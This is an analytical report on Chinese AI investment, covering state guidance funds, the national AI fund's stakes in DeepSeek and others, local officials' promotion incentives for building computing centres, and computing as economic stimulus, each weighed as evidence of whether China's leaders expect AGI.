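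### What the funds bought

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of where the money went. It combines two commercial investment databases with China's company registration records. Because 73% of the government funds' money passed through other funds first, the study traces ownership through up to four layers, linking more than 90% of the money to companies that make goods or provide services. The resulting data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies.

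The $912 billion total for all strategic industries comes from this study. Beraja and colleagues describe the total in one place as money invested in the decade to mid-2023 and in another as the funds' total capital. These amounts can differ because funds don't invest everything they raise. AI companies received $184 billion between 2000 and 2023, which was 23% of the money invested.

Even that figure uses a broad definition of AI. Beraja and colleagues counted a company as an AI firm if the business description in its registration contained a keyword such as "machine learning", "big data", "robotics" or "automation". About 1.4 million Chinese companies met this test. SCCEI's brief mistakenly gives that as the number of companies the funds invested in. The funds invested in 9,623 companies, many of which probably had no connection to frontier models.

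| | Government funds | Private venture funds |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of money invested | 23% | 21% |
| AI share of transactions | 24% | 22% |
| Where the funds are | Spread across provinces, including poor ones | Mostly in the richer coastal regions |
| AI firms' software output when the funds invested | Lower | Three times more |
| AI firms' later growth in software output | About 500% by the end of 2023 | Less |
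| AI firms' total software output by the end of 2023 | Lower | Higher |

The first row is the most useful for judging motives. If central leaders had expected AGI and steered the funds accordingly, the state's share in AI should have been well above the private share, but the two were about the same. This comparison is weaker if private investors moved into AI because the state favoured it, as they may have. The dates also count against AGI as the explanation. The funds' AI investment grew steadily from 2015, and they made most of it before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led many people to expect AGI sooner.

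The location of the funds also suggests that regional development is a goal. Poor provinces have a larger share of government fund money than of AI companies, and many have almost no private venture funds. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have reason to concentrate its money in the few cities with leading labs. Beraja and colleagues offer a more favourable reading, in which state funds find good companies where private investors don't look. Either way, the evidence covers funds for all industries, so it describes the fund system as a whole rather than a decision about AI.

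Government funds also picked AI companies that looked weaker. Beraja and colleagues counted the software products each company had made before its first venture investment. Companies backed by private funds had produced three times more software than those backed by government funds, though both groups had produced more than companies that received no investment. The state-backed companies grew faster afterwards, which may be partly because they started from a lower base. For example, a company that goes from two products to twelve has grown by 500%, and one that goes from six to twenty-four has grown by 300%, but the second still makes twice as many.

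The growth figures are evidence against the view that the funds simply wasted the money or gave it to friends. They don't prove that officials are good at choosing companies, because a local government that invests in a company can also help it grow by assisting with permits or becoming its customer. They also don't measure progress towards AGI, since a hospital scheduling program and a frontier model each count as one piece of software.

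In Cheng and colleagues' data, government funds favour older companies with more registered capital, which suggests caution. This is compatible with the finding that the state favours companies that have written little AI software, since an older, well-capitalised company may have written little, and Cheng and colleagues looked at all industries. Luong and colleagues cite figures from 2018 that are also consistent with caution. Only about 6% of guidance fund investments were at the seed stage and 19% at the start-up stage, while nearly three-quarters went to companies that were expanding or mature. A manager who has to invest in AI but must avoid an embarrassing loss will tend to choose an established company whose description mentions AI.

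Of the 9,623 AI companies, 4,115 had both government and private investors, and in about 71% of these the government invested first. This order alone doesn't show that private investors were following the state, because government funds might just invest earlier. Beraja and colleagues found some further evidence that private investors were following it. Private money was much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when state money had reached the company through another fund. The effect was also stronger for companies with little software to show, which gave private investors less to judge them by. The researchers read this as a sign that private investors value the government's choice more than its money, possibly because the choice indicates which companies will fit future policy.

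If so, private Chinese investment in AI is not an independent judgment of the technology's future. Companies with both state and private investors account for 27% of the private funds' portfolio. If the 71% applied to money as well as to companies, about a fifth of the private money would have gone to companies that the state had backed first.

### Announced, raised and invested

The amount a government announces for a new fund is a fundraising target. Luong and colleagues found that by early 2020, Chinese officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion), and that the funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of the target. Some of that money then sat idle. When the National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture funds in 2018, one in six had never made an outside investment. By the end of 2021, only about a third of China's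 guidance funds had made any investments.

The announced sizes of new AI funds deserve the same discount until the funds publish accounts. Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan fund in April 2026, and *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (Song, 2026) describes the city's contribution as a small investment meant to attract large private capital. If the fund raised the same share of its target as the funds CSET studied did on average, it would end up with less than 9 billion yuan.

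Conflicting aims explain much of the shortfall. The central government wants strategic technology, the city wants jobs and growth within a few years, and private investors want a profit. In the earlier example, the best use of the 4 billion yuan might be a single lab in Hangzhou. That could suit the private investors and the ministries in Beijing, but it would break any other city's reinvestment rule. Local governments also often expect private investors to contribute two or three times as much as the government does. The best venture firms can raise money without such conditions, so they tend to stay away, and the weaker firms that accept them then struggle to find the rest of the capital.

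Cities also duplicate one another's investments. A government researcher quoted by Luong and colleagues complained that when Beijing named seven strategic industries in 2010, it hadn't expected every province to invest in all seven. Local governments thought each new area would bring them more central money. AI funds have followed a similar pattern. *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金* ("The week in industry funds"; 姚, 2026), a news round-up from June 2026, lists new AI funds in Wuhan and Xiamen alongside funds for cars, advanced manufacturing and Beijing's high-tech industries. Wuhan's and Guangzhou's plans don't require AGI. Wuhan's 1 billion yuan AI fund gets part of its money from a provincial parent fund for humanoid robots, and robots are among its main targets. Guangzhou wants to become a centre for "vertical" models, which serve particular industries.

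### The national AI fund

In January 2025, China's industry and finance ministries set up the 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund with a mandate closer to frontier models. Cao (2025), in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, reports that the fund's mandate is to invest in early-stage AI projects. Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, report that it also covers AI infrastructure and cutting-edge technologies.

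China's national AI fund got all of its money from the third phase of the national chip fund, according to TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support*. The official in charge called the AI fund "national-level patient capital". It has a 13-year term, ending in 2038.

The managers of the 60 billion yuan national AI fund have published no list of investments. 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), a report from Caixin's Chinese edition, identified three disclosed direct investments, all in leading model developers. The fund paid about 980 million yuan for a stake in DeepSeek and 1.4 billion for 1.14% of Kling AI, the video-generation business of the internet company Kuaishou. It also joined a funding round at Moonshot. The prices paid valued each company at more than 100 billion yuan. These are unusual first investments for an early-stage fund,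 but they fit the caution that Cheng and colleagues found in state investors.

新浪网's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a trade account on the Sina news portal, gives a longer but less reliable list of about 16 deals, pieced together from company registrations and press reports. The companies include the speech-technology company iFlytek, a cybersecurity firm and two robot makers. After 21 months, the disclosed payments came to about 5.4 billion yuan, less than 10% of the fund.

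That is slow, because a fund spreading its money evenly over 13 years would have invested about 8 billion yuan by then, and funds of this kind normally invest early so that they have time to sell their stakes. The true figure may be higher, since not every deal has a public price. Still, ministries that thought AGI might arrive by 2030 and could be won with money would probably have spent faster. The slow pace is mild evidence that the people running the fund feel no such urgency. It is weaker evidence about central leaders, who may not follow the fund's deals at all.

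Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was pursuing AGI. A state fund then bought a stake in the company, so his goal evidently didn't deter it.

But the fund supplied only about 2% of the round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan according to The Information, a technology news site. The fund holds 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). It owns its shares directly, while Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the other outside investors hold theirs through a partnership. This may give the fund more access than the size of its investment would suggest. The other investors had various reasons to buy. CATL, for example, was trying to sell power equipment to AI data centres.

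Larger state investments followed a few months later. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's second round. By November 2026, registration records listed China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the round, which would be about 8 billion yuan if the reported total of 105.5 billion is right. That would be eight times what the national AI fund had put into the first round and more than a fifth of China Mobile's computing budget for the year.

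This investment is a substantial sum for a lab that openly pursues AGI, and it suggests stronger state interest in frontier labs than the AI fund alone does. But it bought China Mobile only a little over 1% of the lab. China Mobile also has an obvious commercial reason to invest, since it is building computing networks and wants customers for them.

### A longer fund and tighter rules

A second national fund has an even longer horizon. In March 2025 the NDRC's chairman, Zheng Shanjie, announced a state venture capital guidance fund for cutting-edge technology, which is meant to raise $138 billion over 20 years. AI is only one of the fund's fields, although Nover's article about it is titled *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. Someone who expected AGI within five years would have no special reason to choose a 20-year fund. The long term makes more sense as a response to a familiar problem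 in Chinese technology finance, where investors want their money back before a young company has had time to develop a product.

Central leaders have tried to restrict local funds. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council issued guidelines on government investment funds. The guidelines forbid governments to set up funds to attract companies to their area, and encourage governments to lower or drop local reinvestment requirements. County governments must tightly control new funds. Under the guidelines, evaluators should also not judge a fund by its loss on a single project or in a single year, which should make it easier for funds to back risky young companies.

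The ban shows that the State Council thought many local funds had been used to compete for companies. If local governments obey it, there will be less reason over time to read local AI funds that way. But they could get around it, because a city can describe almost any fund as support for an emerging industry. Guangzhou launched its fund fifteen months after the guidelines came out, and said the aim was to make the city a global hub.

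### Who put AI on the list

Guidance funds can explain much of the investment in AI without any belief in AGI. In the spending equation, putting AI on a priority list raises m, the value of AI spending for reasons other than AGI, for every official and fund manager who has to follow the list. One decision in Beijing can lead to thousands of purchases, so evidence about the leaders' beliefs has to come from that decision.

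Central leaders may have put AI on the list because they expect AGI. If so, all of the spending would stem from AGI expectations, even though the people who carry it out don't share them. The funds' records don't rule this out. A leader who expected AGI might well use the funds, since they already exist and mostly spend other people's money.

The choice to make AI a priority is weak evidence that Chinese leaders expect AGI, because leaders who didn't expect it would almost certainly have made the same choice. They could want AI for factories, hospitals, weapons or exports. If the probability that such leaders would make AI a priority is 0.95, the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 1.05, which would raise an analyst's estimate that leaders expect AGI from 20% to 21% at most.

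The leaders also gave up little by naming AI a priority, and revealed preference works best when people give something up. Cities, state companies and private investors provide most of the money, and the central government can name biomedicine, quantum computing and robots as priorities too without having to rank them.

The national AI fund is a partial exception, because its 60 billion yuan came out of a 344 billion yuan fund for chips. The ministries and the chip fund's state shareholders gave up about 17% of the money for chips, another high priority, to buy shares in AI companies. That is better evidence of how much they value AI than any list, though they could value it highly without expecting AGI. But spread over 13 years, the 60 billion yuan comes to only about 4.6 billion a year, or half of one percent of the AI capital spending that Rhodium Group projects for 2026.

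## Why local officials invest in AI

Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people in Inner Mongolia, had about 190,000 petaflops of computing capacity in 2026 and aims to pass 2 million (2,000 EFLOPS) by 2030. Its target is nearly as much AI computing power as all of China had in June 2026 and about a fifth of the industry ministry's national target for 2030.

*全力建好全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点* ("Go all out to build a national computing hub"; 及永乾, 2026) sets out Ulanqab's plan, citing the city's wind power, cool climate and fibre-optic link to Beijing, and the growth, investment and jobs that data centres bring. None of these reasons depends on AGI. The city also started long before most people had a view on AGI. When Xi Jinping visited in October 2026, the head of Ulanqab's big-data bureau told him that the city had been planning a computing industry since 2013, according to *Inner Mongolia Daily*'s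 *总书记为算力产业发展引航聚力* (2026).

Wind and cold air draw data centres to Ulanqab, but they don't explain why Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, wants a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes nationwide competition in which some major cities are losing new data centres to towns and counties. One common explanation for this competition is that local officials want to be promoted.

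### How a priority turns into a local project

A local leader's next job depends on the Party committee one level up. Provincial leaders promote the heads of cities, and city leaders promote the heads of counties. These superiors set priorities but can't easily see whether a subordinate has made wise decisions, so they judge by results they can observe and credit to one person, such as growth, new investment and large projects.

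A computing centre suits this system because it takes only a year or two to build, has an opening ceremony and has a capacity figure that a city can compare with its neighbour's. Jiashan, a county bordering Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre with 15,000 petaflops. Local officials said it would process data faster than traditional American supercomputers, according to Zhejiang media reports cited by Chen. That sounds impressive to a superior, but the comparison probably means little, because supercomputer rankings use calculations of much higher numerical precision than AI chip ratings do.

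The costs of an AI investment can come due after the official who approved it has left. A term of office is formally five years, but many city leaders move on after three or four. Suppose a party secretary has a city-owned company borrow 1 billion yuan for a computing centre, which opens after a year. The centre earns 120 million yuan a year after power and staff costs for five years, and then the chips are obsolete and the loan falls due. If the secretary leaves at the end of the third year, the city has reported 1 billion yuan of investment in a national priority, and the centre has earned 240 million yuan. It will earn only 600 million in total, so the successor has to find the other 400 million, plus the interest.

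In the spending equation, the secretary's m includes a career reward that is worth nothing to the city, and the secretary personally bears very little of c. Such an official would therefore keep building well after the city should stop.

The same incentive leads officials to copy each other. Officials of the same rank compete for a few higher posts, so promotion depends on how they compare with one another.

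| | The priority pays off | The priority disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Official invests, as most peers do | Level with peers | Level with peers, and can blame national policy |
| Official stays out | Behind peers | City has saved money, but has no project to show |

Staying out of AI investment helps only if AI disappoints, and even then most of the benefit goes to the city rather than the official. An official who privately thinks AI is overrated may therefore still find it safest to invest. The advantage of investing also grows as more peers do it, so one signal from Beijing can start a self-reinforcing wave of similar projects.

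### Whether results earn promotion

This explanation holds only if superiors reward results, which political scientists and economists have disputed for two decades. Li and Zhou's *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005) is the classic evidence that they do. It followed 254 provincial leaders in 28 provinces from 1979 to 1995 and recorded whether each was promoted, kept in place or removed. Leaders whose provinces' average growth during their tenure was one standard deviation above the mean were about a third more likely than usual to be promoted and a little under a third less likely to be removed. For an official with a 9% chance of promotion in a given year, an increase of a third means a 12% chance.

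Twelve percent is a meaningful reward, but other factors determine most of the outcome. Party leaders may also choose provinces that are about to do well for the officials they already plan to promote, which would produce the same result.

Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, looked at rank in the Party's Central Committee. The Party lists alternate members by the votes they received, but it hides the rank of full members by listing them by the number of strokes in their surnames. Shih and colleagues built a statistical method to estimate the hidden ranks and applied it to the Party congresses from 1982 to 2002. They found no evidence at any of these congresses that fast economic growth had earned an official a higher rank. Ties to top leaders through a shared home province, school or workplace mattered a great deal, as did education and how much revenue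 a province collected.

These two findings conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different outcomes. An official can move to a better post without rising in the Central Committee. The revenue result also suggests that superiors did reward one kind of performance, which was raising revenue.

Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting findings on whether growth helps officials win promotion. They studied the careers of provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009, counting leaders as connected if they had once worked alongside a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. Growth helped connected leaders win promotion and did little for the others. They suggest that promoting someone able is risky for a top leader, because that person could become a rival, and that having worked together makes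 loyalty more likely. If this is right, an average over all officials understates the incentive for connected officials and overstates it for the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that good growth adds six percentage points to a connected official's chance of promotion and nothing to anyone else's. If a third of officials are connected, the average effect is two points, which a study could easily miss.

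*Does Performance Matter?* (2018), by Landry, Lü and Duan, is probably the most relevant evidence for computing centres. They compared provincial, city and county leaders between 1999 and 2007, and found that economic performance counted for more in promotions at the lower levels, even after accounting for political connections. A county chief poses no threat to anyone in Beijing, so superiors can judge on results. Provincial leaders may one day sit in the Politburo, where loyalty matters more. The places now competing for data centres are mostly cities, counties and even towns, where the promotion incentive appears to be strongest.

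None of the four studies is about AI, and all of their data end before Xi came to power in 2012. In 2013 the Party's personnel department told evaluators to stop ranking officials mainly by economic growth. That could have weakened officials' incentive to invest, or shifted it from growth in general to whatever else their superiors ask for, including AI. The second seems more likely, because officials still need achievements to show their superiors. But this is an inference from older behaviour, and nobody has yet shown that Chinese mayors who build computing centres are more likely to be promoted.

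Local officials may also want the centres to help the city's budget. A Yicai editorial of 26 November 2026 blames the rush on "distorted incentives" and names tax shares, retained profits and the way governments count GDP, but doesn't mention officials' careers. A mayor with no hope of promotion would still want the tax revenue, especially after the fall in land sales.

### Copying, and what limits it

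*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that local governments follow the centre. The paper uses large language models to analyse 3 million documents issued by central, provincial and city governments between 2000 and 2022, identifying which industries each policy favoured, which tools it used, and how it related to policies at other levels of government. It traces how priorities pass down from the centre and spread between regions, and it documents costs such as overcapacity and industries in unsuitable places. However, the documents are better evidence of what officials chose to support than of why, because a city that already wanted an AI park has every reason to cite a national plan when it announces one.

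Recent local AI plans look much alike. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, aims to become a "world computing valley". According to 廉 (2026), it sets aside 128 million yuan a year for support, including 50 million in computing vouchers, and has created a 3 billion yuan industry fund. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, has made AI a core industry. Its support includes computing subsidies, rewards for electricity use and a 2 billion yuan fund (张 and 徐, 2026). Ningxia, a small region in the north-west, plans to quadruple its AI computing power in five years, according to *Economic Daily*'s *走出算力产业发展误区* (2026).

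Some of this likeness is to be expected, because cities that want the same data centres need to offer cheap power and subsidies. In *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) studied provincial policies that cite the national AI plan of 2017. They warn against assuming that provinces simply copy, and stress that local governments have different interests and capacities and adapt the plan to suit them.

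Western China had 32.6% of the country's AI computing power in June 2026, and the north-east had 0.9%. Officials in the north-east want promotion as much as officials elsewhere, so the gap would be much smaller if career incentives alone decided where computing centres went. Cheap power, networks and customers must matter a good deal too.

Outside companies fund much of the AI investment that localities compete for. ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). ByteDance, Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu have all come to Ulanqab. When Ulanqab wins a ByteDance project that would otherwise have gone to Hohhot, national AI spending hardly changes. Cheap land and power lower ByteDance's costs, so it may buy somewhat more compute in total, but Hohhot's annual support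 budget is less than a thousandth of what ByteDance may spend in 2026.

The promotion incentive adds most to national AI spending when a city-owned company builds a data centre and buys the chips itself, because it is then paying for compute that no technology company had asked for. These centres are also the most likely to stand idle. *Economic Daily*'s *"算力荒""算力躺"并存怎么破* (2026) names local state-owned platforms among the main owners of unused capacity, and describes projects approved before anyone had identified customers. But idle capacity doesn't prove that officials were seeking promotion. Everlyn and colleagues trace part of it to an older industry that built small facilities for many ordinary customers before AI companies arrived wanting very large ones.

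### The chip factory in Wuhan

The failure of Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) shows what can happen when a local government backs a project that serves a national priority but that it can't judge. Beijing had made domestic chipmaking a priority well before HSMC was founded in November 2017 in Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan. The company promised to invest 128 billion yuan and make chips at 14 nanometres and later 7, which would have put it ahead of every other manufacturer in mainland China. Its promoters had no record in chipmaking. A private company from Beijing held 90% of the shares, and the district government held 10% through its own company.

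HSMC's private owner never paid in the capital it had promised, so the project depended on public money, loans and unpaid contractors. But it showed visible signs of progress. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as chief executive. In December 2019 it held a ceremony to welcome a lithography machine, the most important tool in a chip factory, from the Dutch company ASML. Within weeks HSMC had pledged the machine to a local bank as security for a loan of about 580 million yuan. Chiang left in the middle of 2020. That July the district government reported a large funding gap and said the project might stall. The district took the company over a few months later, and in early 2021 HSMC, which had never made a commercial chip, told its staff to leave.

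A district government has no staff who can judge whether a plan for 7-nanometre chips is realistic. This one could see that chips were a national priority, that a famous engineer had joined and that a building was going up, but none of this showed that the factory would work. In October 2020 an NDRC spokesperson complained that companies without experience, technology or talent were entering the industry, and said that those who supported such projects would be held responsible.

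HSMC only partly fits the promotion story. Its losses came out in less than three years, too soon for the officials who approved it to have moved safely on. Eagerness and bad judgement, or deception by the promoters, could explain what happened without any career motive. The case is also famous because it failed so badly. Wuhan is also home to Yangtze Memory Technologies, a state-backed company that became a serious producer of memory chips, and from outside, local support for the two looked much the same at the start. The case is therefore little evidence of how often local governments choose badly. It does show that a district can help launch a project worth many times its own budget, in one of the most technical industries, because that industry is on the central government's list.

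### Xi's warnings to local governments

The strongest evidence that local and central motives differ is that central leaders keep complaining about local projects. In July 2025 Xi spoke at a national conference on cities, and *People's Daily* published some of his remarks. He said officials always name the same few things when they propose new projects: artificial intelligence, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked whether every province had to develop in these directions. He also said it wasn't enough to look at growth and the number of big projects without looking at the debt left behind, and he criticised officials who pass problems on to their successors. His criticisms are close to the economists' account of local officials' incentives.

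Xi returned to the subject in Ulanqab on 16 October 2026. He praised the speed and potential of the city's computing industry, and called the national computing network an important decision of the Party's central leadership. But he said his greatest worry about China's leading new industries was still "disorderly development", with everyone rushing in together and then scattering together. He also warned against blind competition by places that ignored their own conditions, in remarks that 及永乾 quotes in full. CCTV's *内蒙古之行，总书记考察算力产业有何深意？* (2026) also reported the message that regions should hold a "correct view of political achievement", the Party's phrase for what an official ought to count as success.

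曾俋理 (2026), in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, took the warning as aimed at localities that copy one another to win central subsidies. The article called the warning rare, but *Economic Daily* had cautioned in May against a rush into computing, and 孟繁哲 (2026) did so again in *People's Daily* in July, while defending building some capacity ahead of demand.

Xinhua's English report of the visit, *Xi Focus* (2026), includes Xi's instruction to finish follow-up projects on schedule but leaves out the warning. An analyst who read only that version would think Xi was urging the country to build faster.

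On 25 November, *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, published a longer diagnosis. *算力供给要避免"一哄而上"* ("The supply of computing power must avoid a headlong rush", 2026) opens with Xi's remarks in Ulanqab and describes local governments competing for an "entry ticket". In the early years, many secured land and resources without working out who would use the compute. Companies owned by local governments bought low-end and mid-range chips that couldn't keep up with large models, and moving software onto those chips was expensive and difficult. Meanwhile, the big internet companies bought advanced chips and ran them at full load. The article warns that if a local centre never attracts paying customers, local state companies face years of debt and cash-flow problems, possibly with financial risk beyond those companies.

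The *Study Times* article predicts that the industry will keep growing, and it doesn't call for less computing overall. It recommends that planners treat the country as a single system, with tighter approval of projects and strict limits on inefficient ones outside the national hubs. It also notes that the rules for sharing tax revenue and counting GDP are unsettled when one province uses another's compute. As long as a province gets more credit for a centre on its own land than for renting capacity elsewhere, its officials have a reason to build their own.

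### Reading the warnings as evidence

Central leaders' complaints about local projects suggest that local officials are not just carrying out the center's wishes. Xi and those around him seem to think at least some of these projects are worth less than they cost, while the officials who approve them think they are worth more. Those projects can't be evidence that central leaders expect AGI, since central leaders would rather not have them.

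The separation isn't clean, because the central government also causes the behaviour it criticises. The Politburo put the computing network on a list of six national infrastructure priorities in April 2026, and the industry ministry has a capacity target. Local officials receive both the targets and the warnings, and Ulanqab's response shows that the targets can outweigh the warnings. The bureau chief who briefed Xi took Xi's questions as approval of the city's early start. 及永乾 promises in an article to avoid blind expansion, but a few pages later sets a goal of raising capacity more than tenfold in five years.

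The warnings also don't show that Xi doubts AGI. A leader who expected it soon would have at least as much reason to object to scattered local data centres, because chips are scarce and mid-range chips in half-empty buildings don't help frontier labs. If such a leader had a 70% chance of issuing these warnings, and one who didn't expect AGI soon had an 80% chance, mainly out of concern about debt and waste, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.9. That would lower an analyst's estimate that leaders expect AGI from 20% to 18%.

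We may learn slightly more from Xi's wording. In July 2025 he listed AI with electric cars among several industries that provinces should enter only if they suit local conditions. In Ulanqab he spoke of extending supply chains and linking the digital economy with the rest of the economy. If he thought AI was about to decide the balance of power, we might expect him to set it apart from cars. But both speeches were for local officials, and even if he believed this, he would have no reason to explain it to a city that rents out land and electricity.

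Enforcement would be better evidence of Beijing's priorities than more speeches. If Beijing starts refusing projects outside the hubs, it will have to decide what to do with the compute it saves. Officials could direct the chips to a few frontier labs, spread them among factories and hospitals, or leave the money unspent. A leadership that expected AGI soon would clearly prefer to send the chips to the labs.

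## Computing centres as economic stimulus

China's central leaders warn cities against building too many computing centres, but they have also included computing in a national construction programme that they hope will help revive the economy. Fixed-asset investment, which covers buildings, roads and machinery, fell 8.1% in the first ten months of 2026, to 36.48 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026). Property investment fell 21.6% and infrastructure investment 5.1%. *China’s Fixed-Asset Investment Decline Deepens* (Yu, 2026) reports that the decline was getting faster, with October investment 16.9% lower than a year earlier. Household spending wasn't filling the gap, as retail sales grew only 0.4% that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Retail Sales Growth Slows to 0.4% as Investment Decline Deepens* (2026).

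Investment in information services, however, grew 20.5% over the same ten months. Officials who need investment to rise have a reason to support one of the few sectors where it is still rising, whatever they think about AGI.

### Why a weak economy leads to building projects

When households and companies spend less, businesses lose sales and cut jobs, which reduces spending further. A government can counter this by giving households money or by paying for construction. China's leaders have mostly chosen construction. *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (Wright, 2026) explains that Beijing influences the domestic economy mainly by directing credit and government spending, much of which goes through local state companies. Those companies need projects to spend the money on. The International Monetary Fund urged China in February 2026 to do more for household consumption, but Wright found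 no sign in the authorities' reply that they were considering aggressive measures.

The government also has less money for stimulus than it used to. Tax and other ordinary revenue fell from 21.7% of GDP in 2015 to 15.4% in 2025, and the overall deficit reached 9.0% of GDP. Local governments' income from land sales was 4.15 trillion yuan in 2025, less than half its 2021 peak. Combined revenue from taxes, fees and land fell by almost 1.1 trillion yuan in 2025, which Wright says is more than all estimated hardware investment in AI and robotics. He sees no sign that Beijing could carry out another stimulus through its banks like the one in 2009, even if it wanted to.

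In the first half of 2026, the gap between local governments' revenue and spending narrowed by only 15.3 billion yuan, or less than 0.2%, according to a mid-year review of local financing companies by S&P Global's Chinese rating arm (2026). Because the gap barely changed, projects that companies pay for are especially attractive to officials.

### How a computing centre gets its money

Banks normally lend to a large Chinese project only after its owners have put in some of their own money, called project capital. Suppose a computing centre costs 1 billion yuan and the owners must supply 20% of it, but the owners, a city-owned company and a telecom carrier, can raise only 130 million. If a policy bank, a state-owned lender that finances government priorities, adds 70 million as capital, a commercial bank can lend the remaining 800 million. The centre might not have gone ahead without the policy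 bank's money, even though it covered only 7% of the cost.

China's three policy banks put 800 billion yuan into projects in 2026 through a special financing tool, up from 500 billion in 2025. Xinhua's *China issues 800 bln yuan via financial instruments to expand investment* (2026) reports that they used all of it as project capital. The projects cost a combined 11.6 trillion yuan or so, which makes the policy banks' share about 7%. The tool didn't necessarily bring about the other 93% of the spending, since some of these projects would have found enough capital anyway. *China Starts Deploying USD119.3 Billion Through New Financing Tool* (Du, 2026) describes the tool as part of the government's efforts to steady investment and support growth.

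It is hard to tell how much of this money went to computing centres. Xinhua reports that a large share went to AI and the digital economy, but the banks' categories are much wider. The China Development Bank's 179 billion yuan for priority fields also covers green development, biomedicine and consumption. Adding the corresponding amounts from the other two banks gives about 440 billion yuan, or 55% of the total. This is an upper limit for AI, and the true amount could be far lower.

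Local governments can also issue special-purpose bonds, which they are supposed to repay with income from the projects the bonds finance. A 2024 bond plan from Longyang, a district in the south-western city of Baoshan, compares the expected income of a digital infrastructure project with its running costs, taxes and debt payments. A computing centre would earn its income mainly by renting compute to customers. If it doesn't find them, the local government still has to pay the bondholders.

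Beijing has made these bonds easier to use for new industries. Wang (2024) reports in *Localities get more say with special bonds* that rules from December 2024 let local governments spend the money in more fields. Cheng (2025) adds in *Adjustments in Local Government Special Bonds System* that the bonds can now serve as project capital for some emerging-industry infrastructure. If the centre in the example qualified, the city could borrow its share of the 130 million yuan that the owners were supposed to provide from their own money.

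But computing projects have to compete for this money with older debts. The 2026 quota for new special-purpose bonds is 4.4 trillion yuan, the same as in 2025, and local governments will also use it to replace hidden debt and pay overdue bills (Chen 2026, *China Retains USD638.3 Billion Special Bond Quota to Fund Local Projects*). They already owe 40.21 trillion yuan on such bonds (曹 2026, *地方政府专项债券2026年上半年发行情况及展望*, a review by the rating agency Dagong). The central government can borrow more easily. In April 2026 it allocated 216.8 billion yuan from ultra-long special treasury bonds to 336 projects in fields that include AI infrastructure (Zhu 2026, *China Issues Second Batch of Key Projects for 2026*).

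Some of the money comes from guidance funds and state companies. 张 and 徐 report that Jiujiang's 2 billion yuan fund, which prioritises power and computing infrastructure, has paid out 1.085 billion. China Mobile invested 15.6 billion yuan in computing networks in the first half of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's Korean service. That was about 41% of its budget for the full year.

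Private companies mostly fund computing centres with profits, share sales and bank loans. Jinko Power, a solar energy company, says it intends to take part in a one-gigawatt computing centre in Ningxia that would cost about 24.5 billion yuan ($3.6 billion). American data centres of that size cost tens of billions of dollars, so the figure probably excludes the cost of most of the chips.

The source of the money is only a rough guide to the motive. Wright sees little practical difference between government spending and policy-driven lending in China, because the same local state companies do the spending and the same banks finance it, either by buying government bonds or by making loans. A bank loan to a city's computing company can therefore be stimulus even though it is not in the budget. Stimulus is a much less plausible motive for ByteDance or Alibaba, which have no responsibility for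 national demand and would bear the losses from compute that nobody wanted.

### The Six Networks programme

The main official programme that links computing to stimulus is the Six Networks, which China's leaders adopted in April 2026. It covers water, power grids, computing, telecommunications, underground city pipes and logistics. The brokerage China Securities estimates that the programme will cost more than 26 trillion yuan by 2030, nearly 50% more than was invested in the same six sectors in 2021–2025, according to The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026).

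Stimulus depends on the increase in spending, since the economy had already absorbed the earlier level. An increase of nearly 50% is almost 9 trillion yuan over five years, or about 1.7 trillion a year. China's GDP was more than 140 trillion yuan in 2025, according to an official at the National Bureau of Statistics, so the programme would add about 1.2% of GDP to annual investment in these sectors. That is a substantial stimulus if the money arrives, but computing accounts for only about 15% of the total.

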